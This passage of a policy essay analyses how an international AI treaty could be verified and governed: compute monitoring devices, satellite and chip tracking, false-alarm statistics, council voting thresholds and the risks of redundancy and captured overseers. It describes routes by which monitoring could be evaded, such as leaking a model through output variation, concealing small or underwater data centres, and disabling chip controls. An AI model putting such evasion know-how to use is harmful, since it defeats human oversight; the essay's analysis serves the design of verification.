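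To encourage reports, Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous channels, rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors. Interviewers would ask only a narrow set of agreed questions so that employees didn't have to reveal trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews much more useful, but the paper does not recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them. Reporting and interviews both become less effective as AI takes over research and teams shrink, although people will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

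National intelligence is the only means of detection that can work without any cooperation from the accused state. States without strong spy agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since both would have strong reasons to. But other governments can't easily check an agency's evidence, and they will remember the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

An institution founded today could count on the three of the six layers that rely on people, plus ordinary inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says physical inspection is usable now but takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. According to MIRI, inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that most of the other methods need years of development, but that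 more access can often make up for missing technology. Governments would have to agree to grant that access.

Inspectors with access could also restrict what a data centre can do. *Mechanisms* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow connections to everything else. Inspectors would not need to see any code to enforce these limits. Such a group can still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it can't efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange large updates.

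### Devices that two rivals could trust

If the inspecting country builds the monitoring devices, the data centre's owner will suspect espionage, and if the owner builds them, the inspectors will suspect that the devices leave things out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

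One monitoring device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It calculates hashes of all the data that pass through, short codes that change if the data change and that nobody can turn back into the data. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. An optical splitter, a passive component with no software, gives the owner a copy of the light on the inspectors' cable to confirm that only hashes are leaving.

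The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching data into a secure facility. Computers there rerun the work and report whether it complied, without showing the inspectors the data.

The device also uses random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

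If the owner has falsified a fraction p of the records, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, regardless of how much data the centre handles. A sample of 3,200 checks has a 96 per cent chance of finding a false record if one in a thousand is false, but only a 27 per cent chance if one in ten thousand is. The members therefore have to decide how small a fraction of false records they want to be able to detect.

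Cankaya and colleagues had not yet tested the design in hardware when they published it in June 2026. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Other researchers have built similar traffic-cleaning equipment that works at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for some months.

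The biggest gap they identify is in the model's answers. Because of how chips round numbers, the same question can produce slightly different text on different runs, and an owner could hide information in that variation. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that makes answers exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. They report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software with a frontier model in April 2026. The device would still not reveal a forbidden computation whose results stay inside the building.

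A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and control which other chips it connects to. *Mechanisms* estimated in late 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research that year, roughly the price of 140 H100s. That is probably too little to develop a device that would withstand attacks by both American and Chinese intelligence agencies.

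### Data centres that nobody declared

Neither device helps in a building that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals and finds that they focus mainly on monitoring known sites. It argues that searching for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as the number of chips needed for dangerous training falls.

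Cooling equipment is the main visible sign of a large data centre. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A thousand H100s can use a chiller like those on supermarkets or hotels, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with an ordinary air conditioner. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an owner trying to conceal a site might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

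Satellite imagery is a good check on declarations about data centers, but it can't show the number or type of chips inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match the visible construction.

These limits are a serious problem for a low training threshold. At the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, the hundred H100s in the container would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months.

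Tracking chips is probably easier than searching for data centres. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, although it looked only for large data centres and has located those housing just 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If members tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began, because the hidden stock could only shrink after that.

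An owner who hides a data centre from one means of detection may become more exposed to another. For example, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), researchers had not seriously investigated whether anyone could detect a data centre on the seabed. But Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build one, so the owner would have to rely on those companies' employees to keep quiet.

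### What several layers add, and what they share

If three layers each detect half of all violations and are independent, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.5³, or one in eight, so together they detect 87.5 per cent. If the three layers instead succeed or fail together in 30 per cent of cases, they do no better than a single layer in those cases. The combined rate falls to 0.7 × 87.5 + 0.3 × 50, or about 76 per cent, and nearly twice as many violations escape.

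| Number of layers | Fully independent | Linked in 10% of cases | Linked in 30% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 84% | 76% |
| 6 | 98% | 94% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 95% | 85% |

If 30 per cent of cases are linked, no number of layers can detect more than 85 per cent of violations. Three layers linked in 10 per cent of cases detect about as many violations as six linked in 30 per cent. A designer with a limited budget may therefore improve detection more by separating the existing layers than by adding new ones.

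In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Several causes could each defeat more than one of the six layers. Taps and sensors may send their data to the same secure facility for analysis, and a back door there would defeat both. Employees too frightened to report a violation will probably also lie about it in an interview. A government that expels inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002, disables nearly every layer except national intelligence.

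When there is an expulsion, the other members at least know that something is wrong. Common causes that go unnoticed are more dangerous, such as a flawed design that every member has copied. Members can reduce the risk by buying equipment from different suppliers, having separate teams analyse the data, and keeping some methods secret. But Baker and colleagues recommend open, identical designs for taps and sensors so that both sides can examine them, and this makes a shared flaw more likely to affect everyone. They suggest publishing some details and withholding others, which seems a reasonable compromise.

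One layer of detection can also strengthen another. Someone who wants to defeat the chips' security features needs engineers to find a weakness or alter a design, and any of those engineers might reveal the plan. The calculation above leaves this out, so it may underestimate the chance of detection.

The less likely a violation is to be detected, the larger the penalty has to be. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a penalty that was certain to be applied had to exceed 2 to make racing unattractive. With a 76 per cent chance of detection it has to exceed 2.6, and with a 50 per cent chance, 4. These percentages are illustrative. Most of the technical layers don't exist yet, so nobody can measure how well they work.

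### Why most alarms will be false

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose two of 200 monitored sites are cheating, and inspectors use a test that detects 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sites. On average, the test produces 1.8 real alarms and 9.9 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the alarms are real.

Adding layers can make this worse. In the next table, three independent layers each detect half of cheats and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest sites. The institution can investigate when any one layer raises an alarm, or wait until two or all three do.

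| Layers that must agree | Cheats detected, out of 2 | False alarms, out of 198 | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 1.75 | 28.2 | 6% |
| Any two | 1.0 | 1.4 | 41% |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.02 | 91% |

To achieve the 87.5 per cent detection rate in the earlier example, an institution must be willing to investigate about 28 innocent sites. If it waits for two layers to agree, it will miss half of the cheats. The right row of the table depends on how the institution plans to respond. An alarm from one layer might be enough for a letter asking for an explanation, but shutting down a data centre on that evidence would be reckless.

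This is a reason to investigate in stages. If inspectors apply a second, independent test with the same 90 and 5 per cent rates to each of the 11.7 flagged sites, about 1.6 cheats and 0.5 honest sites remain flagged. This means 77 per cent of the remaining alarms are real, but the share of cheats detected falls from 90 to 81 per cent. The tests must again be independent. If half of the flagged honest sites would fail the second test for the same innocent reason they failed the first, such as an unusual cooling system, only about 24 per cent of the remaining alarms are real.

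Baker and colleagues list steps an inspectorate can take when its evidence is ambiguous, from least to most burdensome. It can ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It can investigate the site more closely, with more samples and interviews. If doubt remains, it can ask for access it would not normally have, such as to more detailed test results or, eventually, the code itself. In an emergency, it can demand that the owner turn off some or all of its AI chips while the investigation continues. They also mention partial penalties for a member that might otherwise accumulate repeated ambiguous violations.

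If inspectors demanded a pause after every first alarm in the example of the 200 sites, they would stop about ten compliant data centres for every two violating ones, and owners would soon stop cooperating. But a guilty owner benefits from every week of delay, so each step needs a deadline. As an illustration, two weeks for an explanation, a month for a closer investigation and another month for special access would use a quarter of the ten months the ten states had in the earlier example.

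### How much certainty is enough

When American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests, seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted its inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors, and the two governments argued for three years about how many visits to allow.

In August 1960 the United States proposed 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union three, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. Fifteen months later the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the inspectors would be spies. After the Cuban missile crisis it again offered two or three. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the United States had already reduced its request from 12–20 to 8–10. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to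 four. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official American record, notes that Dean denied this and that no interpreter had been present at the conversations.

By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year. In April it joined Britain in proposing a single quota for seven years, which reporters believed to be 30 inspections (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). Pooling the quota was clever because inspectors could have saved visits for a suspicious year. But on 15 July Khrushchev refused all inspections, and within weeks the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water and allowed them only underground.

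Suppose, for illustration, that 50 unexplained tremors occurred each year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. They would find at least one test 28 per cent of the time with three visits, 55 per cent with seven, and 93 per cent with 20. How many visits would have been enough also depends on what five secret tests would have been worth to the Soviet Union, how much exposure would have harmed it, and how many foreign inspectors it could tolerate, and even Kennedy's officials disagreed about the number.

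Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, concludes that both sides' figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, though technical evidence limited what anyone could plausibly claim. Underground explosions could be muffled, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Daley describes how opponents of a complete ban used this uncertainty by assuming the conditions most favourable to a cheat and arguing that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty.

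An AI agreement would invite the same tactics. Its members would have to decide how large a secret training run they must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. Daley recommends that experts from both sides test the detection methods together before negotiating positions harden, using agreed assumptions about how a member might cheat and publishing the margins of error. An international group of seismologists and other scientists did this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its work in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

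The 1963 treaty also suggests that governments unable to agree on the level of certainty may settle for a narrower ban. It covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and both went on testing underground. The equivalent for AI would be to limit only the runs that need very large data centres. Such an agreement would be worth having if danger came mainly from the largest runs, but it would become less valuable as smaller runs caught up.

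### Secrets and the power of the inspectors

Khrushchev's complaint about spies was partly justified. Inspectors who check a data centre can learn how quickly a country could expand its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites are used for military work, and how a leading company trains its models. Daley argues that this creates a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side more uncertain. Politicians on that other side use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis doesn't break the circle, because it also helps inspectors infer secrets from harmless-looking records, including ones they collected years earlier.

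The main safeguard is to limit how much information can leave. Baker and colleagues describe a secure facility in which the inspecting country supplies and operates the computers, while the inspected country controls everything that goes out. A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" takes only one bit. A model can run to terabytes, so a narrow channel protects well against its theft. But a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal a valuable algorithm, so even slightly more detailed reports carry some risk.

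Daley would make this a general requirement, which he calls filterability. It should be possible to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. Filterability also can't prevent intelligence agencies from combining the official results with what they learned elsewhere.

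Verification can also concentrate power. The strongest version of the chip-based layer would use chips that run only with a current licence. That would help greatly against hidden data centres, since stolen or smuggled chips would soon stop working. It would also let whoever issues the licences switch off another country's AI industry.

One proposed safeguard would require approval from several parties before anyone could disable a chip. Another would have each country issue licences to itself, using a small set of machines that inspectors monitor. The inspectors would learn of every licence but could not refuse one. The second arrangement looks much easier for rival governments to accept, because each would give up some privacy but keep control of its own chips.

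Baker and colleagues would also restrict verification to very large computing projects, so that inspectors have no reason to examine ordinary companies or home computers. This protection weakens as algorithms improve, because the same job then needs less computing power, and an institution that wanted to keep preventing it would have to inspect many more, smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can prevent a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

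## Dividing authority among overseers

Those who judge the evidence that inspectors collect may also defect. A council member might protect an ally, or invent a violation to shut down a rival's data centres. Dividing authority can prevent any single defector from controlling the outcome, but each division also gives defectors another opportunity to obstruct the process.

### Failing to act and acting wrongly

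Overseers can fail to act on a real violation or punish a member that obeyed the rules. Most changes to a voting rule make one of these errors rarer and the other more common.

Suppose a council of seven votes on whether to suspend a data centre. Each honest member votes to suspend in 80 per cent of real violations and 10 per cent of innocent cases, independently of the others. Defectors always vote the wrong way. In the last row, a single head, picked at random from the same seven people, decides instead of the council. These numbers are illustrative.

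| Votes needed to suspend | Violations missed, no defectors | Innocent sites suspended, no defectors | Violations missed, two defectors | Innocent sites suspended, two defectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 7 | Under 0.1% | 52% | Under 0.1% | 100% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 6% | 41% |
| 4 of 7 | 3% | 0.3% | 26% | 8% |
| 5 of 7 | 15% | Under 0.1% | 67% | 0.9% |
| 7 of 7 | 79% | Under 0.1% | 100% | Under 0.1% |
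| Single head | 20% | 10% | 43% | 36% |

Requiring all seven overseers to agree gives each one a veto. This protects innocent members almost perfectly, but a guilty member can escape action with just one ally among the overseers, as Syria did in the Security Council. A single head can act within an hour, but the quality of the decisions then depends on who holds the post. A simple majority is a reasonable compromise, though with two defectors it still misses a quarter of violations.

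The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when the overseers disagree. One overseer's veto over a penalty lets the violator carry on, while one overseer's veto over a training run stops the run. Designers who care more about preventing dangerous runs than about permitting harmless ones can therefore give each overseer a veto over training runs but not over penalties.

If up to two of a council's seven members might defect, any voting threshold from three to five is defensible. Requiring three votes guarantees that at least one honest member supports the action. If the threshold is above five, two defectors can block any action by staying away. The council could require three votes for a step it can easily reverse, such as a two-week pause, and five for a lasting penalty.

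### Reaching agreement when some members lie

The table assumes that all seven members see the same ballots. Overseers who confer privately might not, because a dishonest member can tell one colleague that the evidence is damning and another that it is worthless. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) established how large a group must be to agree despite such lies. The paper models the parts of a computer system, some of them faulty, as generals who must all attack or all retreat although some are traitors.

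A three-member oversight body cannot guarantee that its honest members will act together if one member lies. Suppose a chair tells two inspectors, Ana and Ben, whether to pause a data centre. The chair tells Ana to pause, but Ben tells her that he was told to continue. Either Ben is lying or the chair gave them different orders, and Ana cannot tell which. She has to pause in case the chair is honest. But if the chair is the liar, Ben really was told to continue and has to obey for the same reason, so the two honest inspectors do opposite things.

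Adding a fourth member solves the problem. The chair now instructs three inspectors. Each inspector tells the other two what the chair said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one inspector lies, the other two each still have two true versions, so they follow the chair's actual instruction. If the chair lies, all three inspectors have the same three versions and reach the same result, using an agreed default if there is no majority.

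In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f defectors, so tolerating two takes seven members. The procedure also needs another round of messages for each additional defector. In a group of seven, Lamport and colleagues' method takes 156 messages to pass one member's finding around and 1,092 for every member to share its own, which is easy for computers but would be burdensome for diplomats.

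For a council that votes, simple counting gives the same bound. The quorum, q, is the number of votes needed to act:

- The two defectors may refuse to vote, so q can be at most five (in general, q ≤ n − f).
- Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members. At most two of those are defectors, so at least one honest member belongs to both groups (in general, 2q − n ≥ f + 1).

Suppose a council of seven needs five votes to act, and up to two members may defect. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so at least one shared member is honest. Because an honest member will not endorse contradictory decisions, the defectors can't persuade one group to suspend a site and another to clear it. If four votes were enough, two groups might share only one member, who could be a defector. A council of six would also fail, because it would have to be able to act with four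 votes in case both defectors withheld theirs, and two groups of four might share only the two defectors.

An oversight body needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f defectors, unless members sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge. One member can then show another the chair's own instruction. A vote in open session has much the same effect. Either way, five members are enough for three honest ones to outvote two defectors. But signatures don't show whether a silent member is dishonest or merely cut off. If the others must act before they can find out, the body needs seven members again.

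With two defectors on the council, a quorum of five requires all five honest members to vote the same way, and in the table they do so in only a third of real violations. If each of them recognised 99 per cent of violations instead of 80, they would all agree about 95 per cent of the time. Better evidence would therefore help this council more than another change to its voting rule.

### Giving honest members a reason to be honest

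Unlike a working computer, which follows its program, a government needs a reason to follow a procedure. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) applies fault tolerance to people. Up to k members are "faulty", meaning they act unpredictably, through error or malice, and nobody knows who they are. In a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each member has an action it would not gain by departing from if all the other non-faulty members take theirs, no matter who the faulty members are or what they do. If k is zero, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no member gains by changing its action alone. Eliaz also requires the outcome to remain acceptable when up to k members deviate.

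Suppose the council of seven needs five votes to confirm a violation by a powerful state. For illustration, each member gains 5 if the finding passes, but loses 1 if it publicly voted yes, because the accused state punishes it. If all seven plan to vote yes, any one of them does better by abstaining, because the other six votes are enough. A secret ballot removes this incentive, since the state cannot tell whom to punish. Voting yes is then at least as good as abstaining whatever two faulty members do, and if both vote no, the finding needs all five remaining votes to pass. But a secret ballot also hides which members are defecting.

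Eliaz proves that a planner can design such a procedure if there are at least three members, k is less than n/2 − 1, and the rule for choosing outcomes meets two conditions. For a council of seven, this again allows two faulty members. One condition, k-monotonicity, roughly means that the right outcome can't depend on the preferences of k or fewer members alone. The other, "no veto power", means that if all members but one rank the same outcome first, the rule must allow that outcome. A council with vetoes for the great powers breaks this condition. Such a council might still work, since the condition is not strictly necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

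Kalai (2023) connects fault tolerance to a measure of how well an equilibrium deters defection. The measure is, in effect, the number of members who must defect before another member would gain by joining them. In the ten-state assurance game at the start, once one state raced, the others gained by racing too, so the measure is one. If the arrangement can withstand one racer without serious harm, the measure is two.

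Members may also collude for gain without wanting to wreck the council. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* collects results on when a group of n members, of whom k collude for gain and t are malicious, can do as well by talking among themselves as they would with a trustworthy mediator. With no knowledge of what members want, they can if n is greater than 3k + 3t, so a council of seven can tolerate two colluding or malicious members in total. If everyone can broadcast messages that all the others hear identically, the group can come arbitrarily close to the mediated result when n is greater than 2k + 2t, so a council of seven can tolerate three. This favors plenary sessions with a shared record.

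### What politics does not supply

Both models take the maximum number of defectors as given, although nobody can know it before a crisis. They also count each seat separately, regardless of who controls it. If three governments control three, two and two of the seven seats, one dishonest government may bring three defectors at once. Lamport and colleagues use the same idea in their proof, where each of three generals plays the part of a third of a larger army.

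They also assume that messages arrive, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that everyone can detect a missing message. A cyberattack or a disputed government could break any of these assumptions. Eliaz assumes that members know each other's preferences, but American and Chinese officials spend much of their time trying to discover each other's. Neither model accounts for a defector threatening or bribing an honest member halfway through.

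The largest omission is probably a definition of a correct decision. Lamport and colleagues require that a few traitors cannot cause a bad plan, but they decline to define a bad plan. Their procedure ensures that honest generals act together, so if they all misread the evidence, they will all act on the mistake. The results are still useful for ruling out designs, because a council that could fail even with perfect messengers and members who all know what they want will not do better in a real dispute.

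### The case for overlapping bodies

A single council can fail as a whole, so many scholars prefer several bodies with overlapping duties. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument in 1969. He described a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and he argued that public agencies need backups too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that nobody could detect error in an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts". As with verification layers, if two independent agencies each miss 20 per cent of violations, only 4 per cent escape both.

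In the 1980s, Jonathan Bendor tested Landau's argument on American public transport and found cases in which rivalry between agencies improved planning. Competing agencies had reason to point out weaknesses in each other's proposals that a monopoly could have ignored.

Polycentric governance goes further by having many centres of authority, with none in overall charge. The term goes back to a 1961 article by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren on metropolitan government. Elinor Ostrom later compared American police departments and found that small ones generally served neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, although crime laboratories benefited from size. An AI institution might likewise have several competing inspectorates that share one expensive laboratory for examining chips.

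*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from two other ways of governing AI agents that work together. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents and sets all the rules. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common binding framework. Most proposed AI treaties are federated in this sense, because members keep their own regulators but accept common limits.

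Other recent papers give reasons to expect polycentric AI governance to be robust. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that overlapping centres make governance resilient through redundancy and let societies learn from different approaches, with international coordination focused on preventing catastrophic concentrations of power. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) would spread oversight over developers, the organisations that use their models, regulators and the public, because failures in one area can spread to the others. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) studies AI agents that hand decisions to a leader, and asks whether they set up competing centres when the leader's rule becomes unattractive. That check would be weaker under a worldwide chip regime, because states would have nowhere else to buy chips.

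*From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that dispersed veto points make an institution harder to capture. They do make it harder to force the institution to act wrongly, but they also make it easier to stop it from acting. Suppose five bodies must all agree to a penalty, and someone has an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each one (an illustrative figure). The chance of capturing all five is one in 100,000, but the chance of capturing at least one, which is enough to block the penalty, is 41 per cent. The case for dispersing veto points will rest mostly on analogy until someone develops standard measures of how well such institutions work, which the paper calls for.

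### When more overseers make things worse

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might make the plants less secure, for three reasons that apply equally to inspectorates.

Safeguards can share a cause of failure, and adding a safeguard can even introduce one. An extra guard, for example, might be the insider who helps the thieves. As an illustration, if each body with access to AI companies' secrets independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten such bodies leaks them is 18 per cent.

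People also work less hard when they expect someone else to catch the problem. Suppose one inspectorate catches 80 per cent of violations when it works alone. If two inspectorates each relax and catch only 40 per cent, together they miss 36 per cent, almost twice the 20 per cent that one missed alone. Adding a second inspectorate reduces missed violations only if each catches more than about 55 per cent.

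The third problem is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. If adding a second diligent inspectorate cuts the share of dangerous runs missed from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, but governments respond by permitting more than five times as many risky projects, more dangerous runs will escape notice than before.

These effects need not all be large. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security force, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. Shared failures could make additional guards counterproductive, and shirking made the force less efficient and worsened the shared failures. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire on its own, though it left the system more exposed to the other two. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added that extra guards may feel less valued as members of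 a team, and cited interviews suggesting such effects at some American plants. But he pointed out that none of this shows that more guards would fail to improve security, only that someone has to think about the number. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) adds that burdensome security leads well-meaning staff to find ways around it.

Duplication therefore helps most when the bodies would fail for different reasons and each is accountable for its own results. Two inspectorates could examine the same sites, submit sealed reports before seeing each other's, and face a review whenever one finds something the other missed. If both use the same sensors and draw staff from the same government, the second adds little assurance and creates another possible source of leaks.

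Whether redundancy helps depends on the agencies' loyalties as well as their effort. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a government that assigns a task to several agencies, each with its own preferences. Redundancy can help when the agencies' goals differ from the government's. It helps less when even one agency nearly shares the government's goals, because the agencies may then leave the work to each other and do worse than a single agency would. Redundancy may also be unnecessary if the government can take the task away from a disloyal agency. By this standard, international bodies are good candidates for duplication, since their members agree on little and rarely close an agency once it exists.

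### The council in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives authority to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can initiate action only by consensus. A separate technical body runs the inspections and proposes changes to the rules, but either government can veto its decisions. The council can invite other states to join discussions and may later admit new members.

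Under the draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. Either can refuse, so one corrupt inspector cannot approve a dangerous run alone. The same rule could let a rival delay harmless work, but that seems acceptable given the draft's purpose.

The consensus rule works much less well for enforcement, because the council cannot discipline either member without that member's agreement. The draft has the council approve challenge inspections, so as worded, the government under suspicion could block an inspection of its own sites. Recalling the technical body's head, the director-general, also appears to need consensus. A government that had captured the director-general could therefore keep that person in office for the full four-year term, although the other government could still veto the director-general's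 decisions.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both governments verify compliance independently. The technical body shares its information about declared training runs with both, and neither has to accept the other's conclusions. Duplicate checks are most likely to help when, as here, the checkers are rivals with opposite loyalties. The arrangement is less reassuring for the other members, because the United States and China could agree to overlook each other's violations.

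The draft also lets the director-general immediately change the training limits, the size of the chip groups covered or the boundaries of forbidden research if delay would create a security risk. Such changes last 30 days and then need the council's approval. This allows a quick response in an emergency, while the council's vetoes protect against a reckless director-general after the first month. The draft should state more clearly whether a council member could use its general veto before the 30 days are up, since a member that was violating the rules would certainly do so.

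Admitting more countries with vetoes would make action rarer. If each honest government supports action against 80 per cent of real violations, as in the table, two would agree to act on 64 per cent of them and five on only 33 per cent.

### Separate powers to halt dangerous work

A more ambitious design from 2026 would put most frontier compute in a few secure sites under an international organisation, which would develop AI there on its members' behalf. Its structure comes from the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, whose executive could act quickly but faced checks from member governments and a parliamentary assembly.

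The organisation and its members would have separate ways to stop dangerous work. The organisation could withdraw a violator's access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute, with more votes needed for each harsher step. Members could use remote off-switches to shut down computing sites without the organisation's consent if a large minority, perhaps 30 per cent, agreed. They could also vote to pause AI development against the organisation's wishes. As a last resort, a single state could attack a site, so the organisation would build its sites far from cities.

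The low threshold deals well with the problem of allies who protect a violator. Here is how it would work with ten members:

| Votes needed to switch a site off | Defectors who could shut it wrongly | Defectors who could prevent a justified shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 of 10 | 8 | 3 |

A threshold of three votes out of ten is sensible if a wrongful shutdown means losing a few days of computing. That threshold is much worse if hospitals, banks and armies depend on the same sites, which they probably would if most of the world's advanced AI ran there. If each state has one vote and the eight small states in the earlier example share a patron, that patron can shut down any site at will. Votes in proportion to compute would give the same power to state A, which has 40 per cent of the compute.

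A unilateral right to attack is the "1 of 7" rule from the first table, under which seven honest members together act against more than half of innocent sites. Governments would hesitate far longer before firing a missile than before casting a vote, so that figure overstates how often they would attack innocent sites, though each error would be far worse. The argument for the right is that officials could not cancel it even if the organisation were captured. But any powerful state already has this option, so writing it into the treaty might mainly make its use seem more legitimate.

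### Several signatures before a chip obeys

Chips could enforce some rules themselves. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) report on FlexHEG, the secure processors that sit beside AI chips, describes chips that accept new rules only if a set of "approvers" has signed them. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states might share one signature. If all must sign, nobody can impose rules on a rival, but the approver most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules are.

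The alternative is to require k of n signatures. The majority could then restrict a type of chip that only one country uses, so major states would each demand enough votes to block changes alone. If a change needs five of seven votes, a state needs three to block it, and only two states can have that many.

To ensure that everyone adopts new rules, each version of the rules would expire after about three months, and chips without a current version would lock. An approver could therefore shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign any new version. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips would have a strong incentive to do this.

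Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of approvers extend the old version. If one signature is enough, a dishonest approver can publicly agree to stricter rules and quietly extend the looser ones for its own data centres. The earlier counting argument gives a way to choose how many signatures to require. With seven approvers, two of them dishonest, requiring three signatures guarantees that at least one comes from an honest approver, which would not secretly revive rules it had agreed to replace. Requiring up to five would still prevent the two defectors from coercing the others by withholding their signatures. With three approvers and one defector, an extension should require exactly two signatures. Aarne and Petrie point out the risk that two approvers acting together could then still make demands of the third.

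They also propose redundant hardware, in which each of two rival blocs would make a security processor, every chip would contain both, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. A back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other, and third countries could trust the chip unless the blocs colluded. Either bloc could still sabotage the system by making its own processor fail, so the design protects against secret violations better than against disruption.

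### When the overseer becomes the greater danger

Whoever controls an institution strong enough to stop any dangerous AI project could also use it to shut down a rival's economy or protect themselves from opposition. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong overseer would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 8 per cent, and that permanent rule by a captured overseer would be as bad as the catastrophe. The overseer is then worth creating only if the chance of such rule is below about 12 per cent. People who disagree about strong institutions often disagree about these probabilities.

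Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse their treaty, since it centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They suggest narrow legal authority, control by several countries and public reporting as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If it is decades away, or if governments would take control of it anyway, the treaty's own powers look more dangerous by comparison.

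An overseer's resources probably matter more than its formal powers. MIRI's technical body would inspect and forbid, but it would have no frontier models of its own. The compute organisation in the 2026 design would have most of the world's advanced AI, so anyone who captured it could use those models against members who tried to remove the captors. The design would restrict the organisation to a few uses of AI, such as safety research and defence, and let members monitor its work, but the monitors would have to understand systems more advanced than any they had at home.

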